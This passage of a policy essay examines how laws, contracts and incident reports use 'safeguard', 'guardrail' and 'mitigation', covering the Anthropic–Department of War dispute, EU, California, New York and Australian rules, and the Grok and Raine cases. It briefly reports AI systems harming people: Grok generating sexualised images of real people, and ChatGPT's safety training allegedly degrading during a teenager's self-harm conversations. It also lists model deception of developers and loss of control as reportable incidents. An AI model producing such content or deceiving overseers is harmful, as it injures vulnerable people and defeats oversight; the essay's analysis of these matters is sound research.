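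Both cases may still be ongoing. The government appealed Lin's March injunction in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case en banc (before the full court), and that the case was still open in mid-November. Until a court decides otherwise, the exclusion under section 4713 remains in force and the department can keep Claude out of its systems, whatever happens to the other designation.

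### OpenAI's "safety layer"

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Lin's order does not set out the agreement's terms and describes it only through a competitor's criticism of it. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published in early March. He also accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. Amodei had just lost the department's business, so his account is weak evidence about what OpenAI agreed to.

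The two companies' positions are hard to compare because "safety layer" suggests something technical, such as a classifier or a trained refusal, while Anthropic's two limits were contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them in the department's systems. A technical layer may work better than a clause because it can stop a request before anyone acts on it, but it can do less if the customer can switch it off or the contract permits the use anyway. Comparing the two agreements would require knowing what each contract forbids and who controls each technical measure.

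A technical layer would also give the supplier more of the power that the government said it feared. A developer that accepts "all lawful uses" but delivers a model that refuses some of them has moved the restriction from the contract into the product. GSA's draft clause of the same month tried to rule out such refusals in civilian purchases. If the department agreed to a technical layer with OpenAI, its objection to Anthropic was presumably less about whether a model may contain restrictions than about who controlled them or how much the department trusted the supplier.

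### Confusion or disagreement

The first two of the three questions for deciding whether a word mattered are easy to answer from the record. "Guardrail" had at least two readings, both found in Anthropic's own brief, and they have different consequences. If the guardrails are contract terms, the military has a duty to respect them, and if it doesn't, Anthropic must go to court or stop supplying it. If they are trained behaviour, the supplier should disclose them and the buyer should test for them.

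This blurring arguably helped turn a contract dispute into a security finding. In the memorandum, Michael moved from restrictive terms to an operational veto, and then to a company that could disable its product in battle. Anthropic had only the restrictive terms. The proposal about real-time exceptions may have added to the confusion. A contracts lawyer would understand calling Anthropic for an exception as asking for a waiver, so a commander who didn't call would be breaking an agreement. Someone who thought the software itself blocked certain uses would understand the same call as asking Anthropic to unlock it, so a commander who couldn't get through would have a weapon that didn't work. Judge Lin, who had seen the full record, found a "core misunderstanding", which supports this account.

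The evidence that the parties understood each other is stronger. Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months, and the drafts concerned two named uses. Trump and Hegseth both attacked Anthropic's "Terms of Service", so they knew the restrictions were in a contract. Hegseth's complaint about a veto also makes sense without any software control, because a supplier's contract limits a general's freedom even if the supplier can't see what he does. In April the D.C. Circuit had already called a refusal by Anthropic "the impetus for the determination", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

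The department sent Anthropic its reasons on March 19, and Anthropic replied by explaining what it could and couldn't do to a deployed model. Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. This is close to the situation in the third question, since he reached the same decision again after the confusion had been cleared up. It is an imperfect test, because the correction came when both sides were already in court and a retreat would have been embarrassing.

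The government's statements support both views of whether the meaning of "guardrail" mattered. In March its lawyers told Lin that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the department's term. On that account, the contract clause alone caused the dispute, and what anyone meant by "guardrail" made no difference. By the summer they were arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the real fear, signing would not have removed it, and the difference between a contract clause and a trained behaviour was central. Lin relied on the later statement, while the D.C. Circuit's majority took a view closer to the earlier one.

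The word "guardrail" probably didn't change the outcome. The two sides disagreed about whether a private company may limit lawful military uses of its product, and clearer vocabulary would not have settled that. Clearer vocabulary might still have led to a better memorandum, and perhaps to an ordinary cancelled contract instead of a finding about national security.

The judges disagreed about what "manipulate" meant, and the two readings gave the Secretary different powers. The majority based its ruling on one of them. If one more judge on the panel had accepted Henderson's reading, Anthropic would probably have won on the same facts.

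## Writing AI laws: which words legislators defined

The judges in the Anthropic case disagreed about "manipulate" partly because Congress had not defined it. Courts applying the new AI laws will find similar gaps. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York defined which companies and models their laws cover, but mostly left the words for safety measures undefined.

| Legal text | Which of the four words it uses | Defined? | What depends on the word |
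|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Safeguards in several articles; guardrails and content filtering in a recital | No | Among other things, whether a company may sell certain image generators |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Safeguards | No | A duty to act before releasing a large model |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | None | – | Nothing; the law uses "mitigations", also undefined |
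| New York's RAISE Act, original text (2025) | Safeguards | No | A duty to act before deploying a large model |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | None | – | Nothing; the law uses "mitigations", also undefined |
| Australia's standard and proposals (2024) | Guardrails | By a numbered list | Nothing binding |

### Roles and components in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the 68 terms defined in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. They include "deep fake", "AI literacy" and "floating-point operation", but none of the four words.

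The definitions of roles may matter more for accountability than a definition of "safeguard" would. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the software firm sells the clinic's chatbot under the firm's brand, the firm is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. If the clinic commissions the chatbot from the firm and puts its own name on it, the clinic becomes the provider, even though the firm still wrote the code.

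The closest the Act comes to defining a safety measure is its definition of "safety component". In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised that definition because the old one did not give providers "the necessary clarity". A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. An AI program that checks the chatbot's doses would seem to fit. But being a safety component makes it "high-risk", and so subject to the Act's strict rules, only if it is part of a product that needs an outside assessment under other EU laws, as some medical devices do.

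Sales language can affect whether an AI system counts as a safety component, because the Act takes a system's intended purpose partly from promotional material. A firm that advertises "a guardrail against dangerous doses" helps show that its program has a safety function. A competitor probably couldn't avoid the label by calling the same program a quality check. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety, but a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health.

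The word "safeguards" has at least four uses in the amended Act and its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain an EU law:

- Companies that process sensitive personal data to correct bias need "appropriate safeguards" for people's rights, such as pseudonyms and access controls.
- Regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under official supervision, need safeguards too.
- The AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, is itself subject to safeguards, which limit its powers to inspect and fine.
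- Providers of image generators need safeguards against two kinds of illegal picture.

Context makes the first three clear enough. The fourth is new, and a company's right to sell its product can depend on it.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

The July amendments banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Many general image generators are capable of producing both, so legislators needed a way to separate them from "nudification" apps. Under Article 5(1a), a provider may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also may not sell a general system if all of the following are true:

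1. The system's design, training or features make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result.
2. Users can obtain it without significant technical changes.
3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

Two companies could therefore sell equally capable image generators, one legally and one illegally, and the only difference would be their safeguards. Banned practices carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

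Article 5(1a) doesn't define "safeguards", but recital 12 gives examples covering all seven layers of a deployed system, and guardrails are one narrow kind among them. Data cleaning acts on the training data, refusal training on the model, and "safe prompt design" on its instructions. "Runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters run as checks while the system is in use. Abuse detection supports account enforcement, usage restrictions belong in a usage policy, and a procedure for reporting and removing images is an organisational control.

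Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Recital 12 is looser in one respect, because it treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but don't bind anyone by themselves. Suppose users ask an image app for 200,000 banned pictures a year and its filters stop 99.5% of the requests. The app still produces 1,000 such pictures. The provider would rely on the recital and a victim's lawyer on the article. Defining "safeguard" wouldn't settle their dispute, because both would accept that the filters are safeguards and disagree only about whether they are "adequate".

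The recital is clearer about who is responsible for a missing safeguard. Someone who uses a poorly protected app for a lawful purpose doesn't break the ban, because the provider should have installed the protection. Deployers break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material.

Whether a correction is reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system. A provider that offers its generator through a website can follow up on reports of misuse, but one that released the model for anyone to download has fewer options. The recital takes this difference into account.

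### Safety mitigations and security mitigations

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and much more specific. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting. According to the Commission, the code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The chapter applies to models and not to systems built on them, so it does not cover the clinic's chatbot, though it might cover the underlying model.

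The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) uses "systemic risk mitigations" as a general term that includes safety and security mitigations. Safety mitigations make a model less likely to cause harm. They include filtering its training data, training it to refuse certain requests, and checking its inputs and outputs. Security mitigations protect the model and the computers that hold it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises their purpose as preventing unauthorised release, access or theft.

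This division separates security mitigations from safety mitigations, which the word "safeguard" often combines. If a thief copies a model's weights and trains the refusals away, the company's security mitigations failed first, and its safety mitigations may have worked perfectly until then. Different staff are usually responsible for the two, so a regulator who read only that "the safeguards failed" wouldn't know which team to question.

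The chapter defines how good a measure must be mostly by comparison with what others can do. Signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. Before a model goes on the market, they send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and mitigations, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

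CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The code's legal protection is less clear. According to the recitals of the 2026 amendments, such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies with the Act, though providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

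### California: from protocol to framework

California's legislature used "safeguards" in its first attempt to regulate the most powerful models and dropped the word in its second.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would initially have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It defined "safety and security protocol", the written plan that each developer would have had to follow, but did not define "safeguards". Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm, such as a chemical attack with mass casualties.

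The rest of SB 1047 gives some clues to what "safeguards" meant. The bill required "administrative, technical, and physical" cybersecurity measures, which it called "protections", though HIPAA uses the same three adjectives for its safeguards. The bill also counted "removing safeguards" as one way to modify a model after training. Safeguards in this sense would include both trained refusals and a classifier that someone can switch off.

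American courts have long applied "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. In August 2024, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replaced "reasonable assurance", which developers feared they could not give, with this standard. A court applying the final text would have asked what a careful developer would do, and probably wouldn't have needed an exact definition of "safeguard" to answer.

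SB 1047 would also have required the developer's own protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The legislature could thus leave the meaning of "safeguards" open while making each company write down what it meant by the word.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on the successor bill, quotes most of his reasons. His main complaint was that SB 1047 regulated models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. The quoted passages don't mention undefined terms, but they include the sentence "Proactive guardrails should be implemented", which uses "guardrails"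 in the policy sense of legal rules. Newsom could therefore reject a bill that required safeguards and call for guardrails in the same message without contradicting himself.

The successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. A comparison with the committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), shows that the name of the bill's central document changed over that summer.

| | July draft | Enacted law |
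|---|---|---|
| Name of the document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Definition | Documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks | The same |
| What a developer must do with it | Write, implement and publish it | Write, implement, comply with and publish it |
| How it must describe the measures | "In specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" them |

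The legislature replaced the name but kept the definition almost word for word. It also changed the duties attached to the term, asking for less detail but adding an explicit duty to comply. It dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The committee lists the new name among the amendments made to address opponents' concerns. The law's findings suggest another reason: major developers already published "frontier AI frameworks" voluntarily. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* had used a third name, "Secure Development Framework", for much the same kind of document.

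Even after the change, people in the legislature still used different terms. One analysis of the September text, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), calls the documents "safety frameworks", while another analysis of the bill calls them "protocols". This did little harm, because readers can check the definition in the statute.

The committee used "safeguard" more loosely. On the first page of its July analysis, it reports critics' fears about "prematurely imposing safeguards", where "safeguards" means regulation. Two paragraphs later, it uses "reasonable safeguards" for the measures that SB 1047 would have required of developers. In September, it used "cybersecurity safeguards" for what the bill had called protections.

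### What a company binds itself to

California's *SB 53* (2025) uses none of the four words. It requires a large developer to describe its approach to "applying mitigations" and to reviewing whether they are adequate, but it doesn't define "mitigations" or require any particular one. A developer can face a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, so much of the legal meaning comes from the words the company chooses.

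Suppose one company's framework commits it to "safeguards appropriate to the risk" and another's commits it to a classifier that screens all traffic for requests about biological weapons. If both companies switch off their classifiers for a month, the attorney general has a strong case against the second and a weak one against the first. Developers therefore have a legal reason to be vague, and SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirement that an outsider be able to check the plan.

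Two other provisions limit how vague developers can be. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and may do so in a system card. The meaning of "no safeguards" in a card like Anthropic's could therefore matter to the attorney general as well as to customers, at least where the statement concerns a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so a wrong dose at a clinic falls far below the threshold.

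The law requires regular review of some definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must start recommending updates to "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027. The required review doesn't include "mitigations". For the three terms it does cover, the department must consider whether a company can easily tell if the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

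### New York drops a duty

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a stricter rule than California's SB 1047. An early version on the New York State Senate's website required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", whereas SB 1047 required them only to take reasonable care. The New York bill also banned deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk. Like SB 1047, it defined "safety and security protocol" but not "safeguards".

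The version that both chambers passed in June 2025 kept the safeguards duty, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Supporters also used the word "safeguards" for the law itself. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, a press release from the bill's sponsor, promised "commonsense safeguards" and then listed the bill's requirements, beginning with the publication of protocols. Readers of the release could think that RAISE itself created safeguards, when the bill required developers to create them.

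Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the agreed changes brought the bill closer to California's law. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with one that closely follows SB 53. The new article uses "frontier AI framework" instead of "safety and security protocol", and "mitigations" instead of "safeguards".

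When legislators replaced the word "safeguards", they also replaced a duty to protect with a duty to explain, a change that a reader comparing only the terms could miss. The original text required a developer to have appropriate safeguards, and a court could have found that it did not. The amended text requires the developer to describe its mitigations and comply with its own description. Legislators also removed the ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk and lowered the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million in the early version to $1 million.

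The New York text differs from California's in a few words that could matter. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California's requires them to describe how they "approach" it. A framework that only promised appropriate safeguards would be easier to challenge in New York. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act and may require more reporting. The office could use those powers to ask developers what they mean by "mitigation." In California, by contrast, the September amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

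### Australia's ten guardrails

In September 2024, Australia's industry department published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It listed ten numbered duties and called each one a "guardrail". They included naming someone accountable, managing risks, testing systems, making sure people can intervene, telling users when they are dealing with AI, and keeping records. Most were organisational, as in Canada's discussion paper a year earlier.

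At the same time, the department released a second paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. Nine largely matched the voluntary ones. The tenth required a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system met the rules, whereas the voluntary guardrail was to consult the people an organisation's systems affect.

This could have confused people. A company that announced in late 2024 that it followed "the ten guardrails" might have meant the voluntary list and never assessed conformity. An engineer could have assumed that buying a guardrails product from AWS or NVIDIA would meet the standard, when such a product would help with only a small part of it. But anyone could look up what each guardrail required in the department's papers, which set out the requirements by number.

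Policy then changed for other reasons. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews had shown where existing law fell short. It worried about the cost of regulating AI separately when consumer, privacy and safety laws might already cover the harm. In October the National AI Centre published its Guidance for AI Adoption, which condensed the voluntary standard into six "essential practices". The National AI Plan, published in December, did not proceed with the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise them.

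The change from "guardrails" to "practices" was partly a change of name, since much of the advice was kept. The decision not to legislate was separate. Supporters and opponents were considering the same ten duties and disagreed about whether to make them law, so a clearer word would probably not have saved the proposal.

### Open words or fixed definitions

Lawyers call a general word "open-textured" when it is uncertain how it applies to new cases. H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher who made the idea famous, gave the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but someone has to decide whether it covers bicycles and roller skates. "Appropriate safeguards" is also open-textured. A classifier that blocks requests for weapons is plainly a safeguard, but a warning in the terms of use is a harder case.

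The main argument for leaving such words open is that techniques change faster than statutes. Newsom wrote in his veto message that any effective framework for AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The experts he then convened, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, made a similar point about which models a law should cover. They said policymakers should be able to replace the metrics as well as update the numbers, according to the committee's September analysis. If California had defined safeguards in 2024 as refusal training and output filters, a developer could have argued later that the law didn't cover new kinds of protection, such as limits on an AI agent's tools.

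A second argument is that developers know their systems better than legislators do. In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to let companies design their own safety plans and to have the state act mainly after a catastrophe, when the quality of a company's plan would help show whether it had taken reasonable care. An open word suits that approach, because a court would compare what the company did with what careful competitors were doing. The approach is weakest for the harms SB 1047 addressed. A ruling after a biological attack would come too late for the victims, and there might never be enough cases for judges to make the word's meaning clear.

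The first argument for definitions is fair notice, which means a company should be able to find out whether it is breaking the law before it pays a fine. The EU's legislators accepted this when they rewrote the definition of "safety component" because providers couldn't tell whether their systems qualified. Providers face the same problem with "adequate" safeguards under the image ban, where the possible fine is larger.

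Definitions also make it easier for different authorities to enforce a law in the same way. The recitals of the 2026 amendments warn against "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". The AI Office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. When an unrelated firm builds an image app on the model, a national authority usually supervises it. Without a shared definition, one authority might accept a filter that stops 99.5% of banned requests, and another might demand more.

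Supporters of open terms reply that regulators and standards bodies can supply the detail. But in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in private standards organisations, where the public has little influence. Existing international standards don't supply that detail either, since ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation choose its own controls and targets.

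On balance, defining "safeguard" would do less for fair notice than its supporters might hope. An image company couldn't learn how good its filter must be from a broad definition like that of Bengio and colleagues, "any protective measure", and a narrow definition would soon be out of date. SB 1047 avoided both problems by keeping the general word and requiring the company to supply the details in a plan that outsiders could check. Because a company could write a poor plan and follow it perfectly, SB 1047 also included a separate duty of reasonable care, which SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act lack.

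The legislation and committee records include no court ruling or enforcement decision on an undefined "safeguard," "guardrail" or "mitigation." Some of these texts could not have led to one, because SB 1047 and Australia's mandatory guardrails never became law and the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and the case would probably depend on the words in a company's framework. The EU's ban would test the meaning of "safeguards" more directly, because a regulator that wants to fine the provider of a general image generator under Article 5(1a) will have to decide whether the generator's safeguards were reasonable and adequate.

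## Incident reports: what it means to say that safeguards failed

When an AI system causes harm, journalists or the company often blame its "safeguards" or "guardrails". Incident databases and regulators then record the event on forms, most of which have fields for the harm and the organisations involved. Few have a field for the safety layer that should have prevented the harm.

### From a news story to a database record

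The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a published source, such as a news story or a court filing, and an editor attaches it to an existing incident or opens a new one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The archive records allegations and doesn't rule on them. According to its definitions page, a harm that has yet to occur is an "issue" rather than an "incident", and which term applies usually depends on what someone alleges.

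The editor writes a description of about 500 characters and names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the "implicated systems". None of these fields is for recording safeguards. In the clinic's case, the AI company and the software firm could both count as developers, because the guide uses that word for anyone who built, trained or supplied the technology.

In the guide, "deployer" includes attackers and ordinary users who intentionally used the system, although someone who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer under the EU's AI Act. A researcher who counts incidents by deployer using the guide's definition can't assume the deployers are all businesses. Atherton and McGregor also warn that "implicated" doesn't mean at fault.

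Two taxonomies add detail to some records in the AI Incident Database. Goals, Methods and Failures, described on the database's *GMF* page, links a system's purpose and methods to the "likely technical causal factors" of a failure. The other, from the Georgetown think tank CSET, concentrates on harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) draws on more than 750 incidents, 214 of them classified under the CSET taxonomy, and discusses how uncertain editors often are about cause and severity. Journalists seldom have the logs that would show which safeguard failed.

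The meaning of "safeguard" can determine whether an event is recorded. The database accepts cases of near harm, where something outside the system stopped a dangerous chain of events. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

Suppose the clinic's nurse catches the dangerous dose before the parent sees it. The guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and workflows, so an editor could treat the nurse's approval as a built-in safeguard and leave the event out of the database. Another editor could treat the nurse as an outsider who happened to intervene, like the bank employee in the guide's example who stops a transfer to a scammer. That editor would add the event to the database as a warning about the chatbot.

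A guardrail can also change the category of an event. In slides for NIST, McGregor divided events into accidents, security incidents and misuse, and argued that misuse becomes a security matter "in the presence of guardrails". Someone who gets a hosted model to answer a request it wasn't supposed to answer has broken through a control. Without the guardrail, the same exchange would be ordinary misuse. A company's security team would probably investigate the first case, while the second might go to its trust-and-safety staff.

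### The OECD's 29 criteria

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has tried to make such records comparable. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard.

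The team collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes and kept 29. Seven of these are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, the submitter's details, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident. The names of the organisations that developed or deployed the system are optional and share a single field. A valid report can therefore leave out who was responsible, or list two companies without distinguishing their roles.

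The mandatory field on how the system relates to the incident comes closest to recording which layer failed, but its categories fit some layers of the clinic's chatbot better than others.

| What went wrong | Closest OECD category | Involvement of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The model stated a dangerous dose | Direct cause | Direct |
| An automatic dose checker missed it | Failure to act | Direct |
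| Clinic staff deleted "never state a dose" from the system prompt | Human error by the operator | Indirect |
| The nurse approved the reply without checking it | Overreliance | Indirect |
| The firm ignored a usage policy that required professional review | No clear fit | – |

The framework allows several answers, and the model gave the dose in every row, so a submitter could always tick "direct cause" as well. The framework's example of overreliance is a physician who accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool. That case also fits its definition of a direct cause, an "erroneous output". The tool's vendor might tick only "overreliance" and the patient only "direct cause", and both answers could be true.

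Outsiders can report harm to a public archive, but information about the layers of safeguards usually has to come from the company. Perset and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that authorities may want extra guidelines for collecting information about causes and mitigations from people with "privileged access". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) likewise treats the policy goal and the choice of who submits reports as separate design decisions.

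Much of the existing data comes from news coverage rather than from victims or companies. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort the news its monitor collects. A small model discards events that seem unrelated, and a larger one classifies each remaining event as an incident or a hazard. If articles about one event get different labels, the monitor uses the most common label. Repeated news coverage can therefore affect how the monitor classifies an event.

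Journalists' opinions can also distort severity ratings. An automated classifier built for the AI Incident Database rates severity from a structured list of harms, without the articles' commentary, because its developers found that it contributed to mistakes.

### Incidents that companies must report

Laws require companies to report incidents, but they differ in how serious an event must be and in whether a broken safeguard alone is enough to require a report.

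| Rules | Who reports | What counts | Place of a failed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Part of the provider's investigation |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it | Serious incidents involving the most advanced models, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Part of the required root-cause analysis |
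| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | No separate item |
| New York's RAISE Act, original text | Large developer | Critical harm, or certain events that show an increased risk of it | Could itself be the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developer | Close to California's definition | No separate item |

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system generally has 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the clinic's case, this rule could preserve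 the system prompt and classifier settings as they were when the parent received the dose.

Harm can be indirect. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance gives the example of a doctor who makes a harmful decision because an AI system's analysis was wrong. So a provider can't avoid reporting just because a person, rather than its system, made the decision that harmed the patient. But if the clinic's chatbot counts as a medical device, the provider would report the injury mainly under the EU's medical-device rules.

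The code of practice does the most to identify which layer failed. Developers that sign it must explain which inputs and outputs led to a serious incident, and whether any mitigation failed or someone circumvented it. Since the code divides mitigations into safety and security measures, the report should at least show which kind was involved. These reports go to the AI Office, and the public may never see them.

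California's critical safety incidents are rarer. There are four kinds: harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights; death or injury from loss of control of a model; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

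New York's legislature originally defined a reportable "safety incident" to include a critical failure of "technical or administrative controls" if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm. A developer and the state could have disagreed about whether a lapsed review procedure was an administrative control, and therefore about whether the developer had to report it. The amended act drops that item and uses California's approach, but with a deadline of 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

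A dangerous dose at a clinic would count as an incident under the definitions used by the OECD and the AI Incident Database, but not under California's or New York's. The GSA's contract clause defines "incident" in cybersecurity terms, so it would normally exclude the dose too.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people, including children, to make them look nearly undressed. The campaign group CCDH estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

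On January 2, the Grok account on X wrote that "we've identified lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. News organisations quoted this widely, but the chatbot generates the account's replies, so the statement was weak evidence of what xAI's engineers had found. The word "safeguards" could have meant Grok's trained refusals, an image classifier or both.

The company's own statements described other measures. Musk and X's safety team wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That is a usage policy backed by account enforcement, and it makes the user responsible. On January 9, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Five days later, it announced "technological measures" to stop the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers.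 The company controlled all of these measures, and adding the last one showed that it could do more than punish users.

Regulators mostly wrote about design and risk assessment.

| Who | What they concentrated on | Whom they held to account |
|---|---|---|
| Musk and X, early January | Illegal requests to Grok | Users |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | The tool's design, and X's reliance on reports from users | X and xAI |
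| Ofcom, the UK regulator | X's assessment of risks before a major change, and its handling of illegal content | X |
| European Commission | X's assessment and reduction of risks before it added Grok's functions | X |
| California's attorney general | The production and distribution of the images | xAI |

Each regulator's choice between X and xAI followed from the laws it enforces. Ofcom and the Commission supervise platforms, so they opened investigations into X. California's attorney general could directly investigate xAI, the company that developed the model. Because xAI had bought X in 2025, the distinction between developer and deployer mattered less than it would have for two unrelated firms.

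A definition did limit Ofcom, but it concerned which services the UK's Online Safety Act covers, not the meaning of "safeguard". In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app because of how the act applies to chatbots. Images made in the app could be identical to those made on X, but people shared the latter on X itself, which Ofcom supervised.

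The company and the regulators seem to have understood each other, but X stressed what users had typed, while regulators stressed what the company had let the system produce. Both users and the company can be responsible, since a user who makes an illegal image doesn't relieve the company of its own duties. The EU's July ban later explicitly made providers responsible for missing safeguards in general image generators.

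### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. OpenAI published a post the same day about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, naming two layers that could fail.

The first layer was the model's training. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might mention a crisis line at first and, many messages later, give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. The other layer was a runtime classifier. According to the post, content sometimes got through because the classifier underestimated how serious it was, and the company was adjusting the thresholds.

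Adam's parents describe a different failure. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. If that is right, the classifier often detected the danger, but its flags triggered no intervention. A company can fix an inaccurate classifier by retraining it or lowering a threshold, but greater accuracy won't help if nothing acts on the flags.

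In an amended complaint in October 2025, the parents added the allegation that OpenAI had weakened its instructions for training the model. They said earlier guidelines required it to refuse conversations about self-harm, while later ones required it to keep the user talking and offer support. If so, "the safeguard failed" is the wrong description, because a model that continued such a conversation was doing what its developer wanted. The parents' lawyers have a reason to prefer this account, since a deliberate choice looks worse to a jury than training that wore off unintentionally.

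In its November answer, OpenAI shifted to yet another layer, the terms of use. The company denied causing Adam's death and attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and users from bypassing its protections. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

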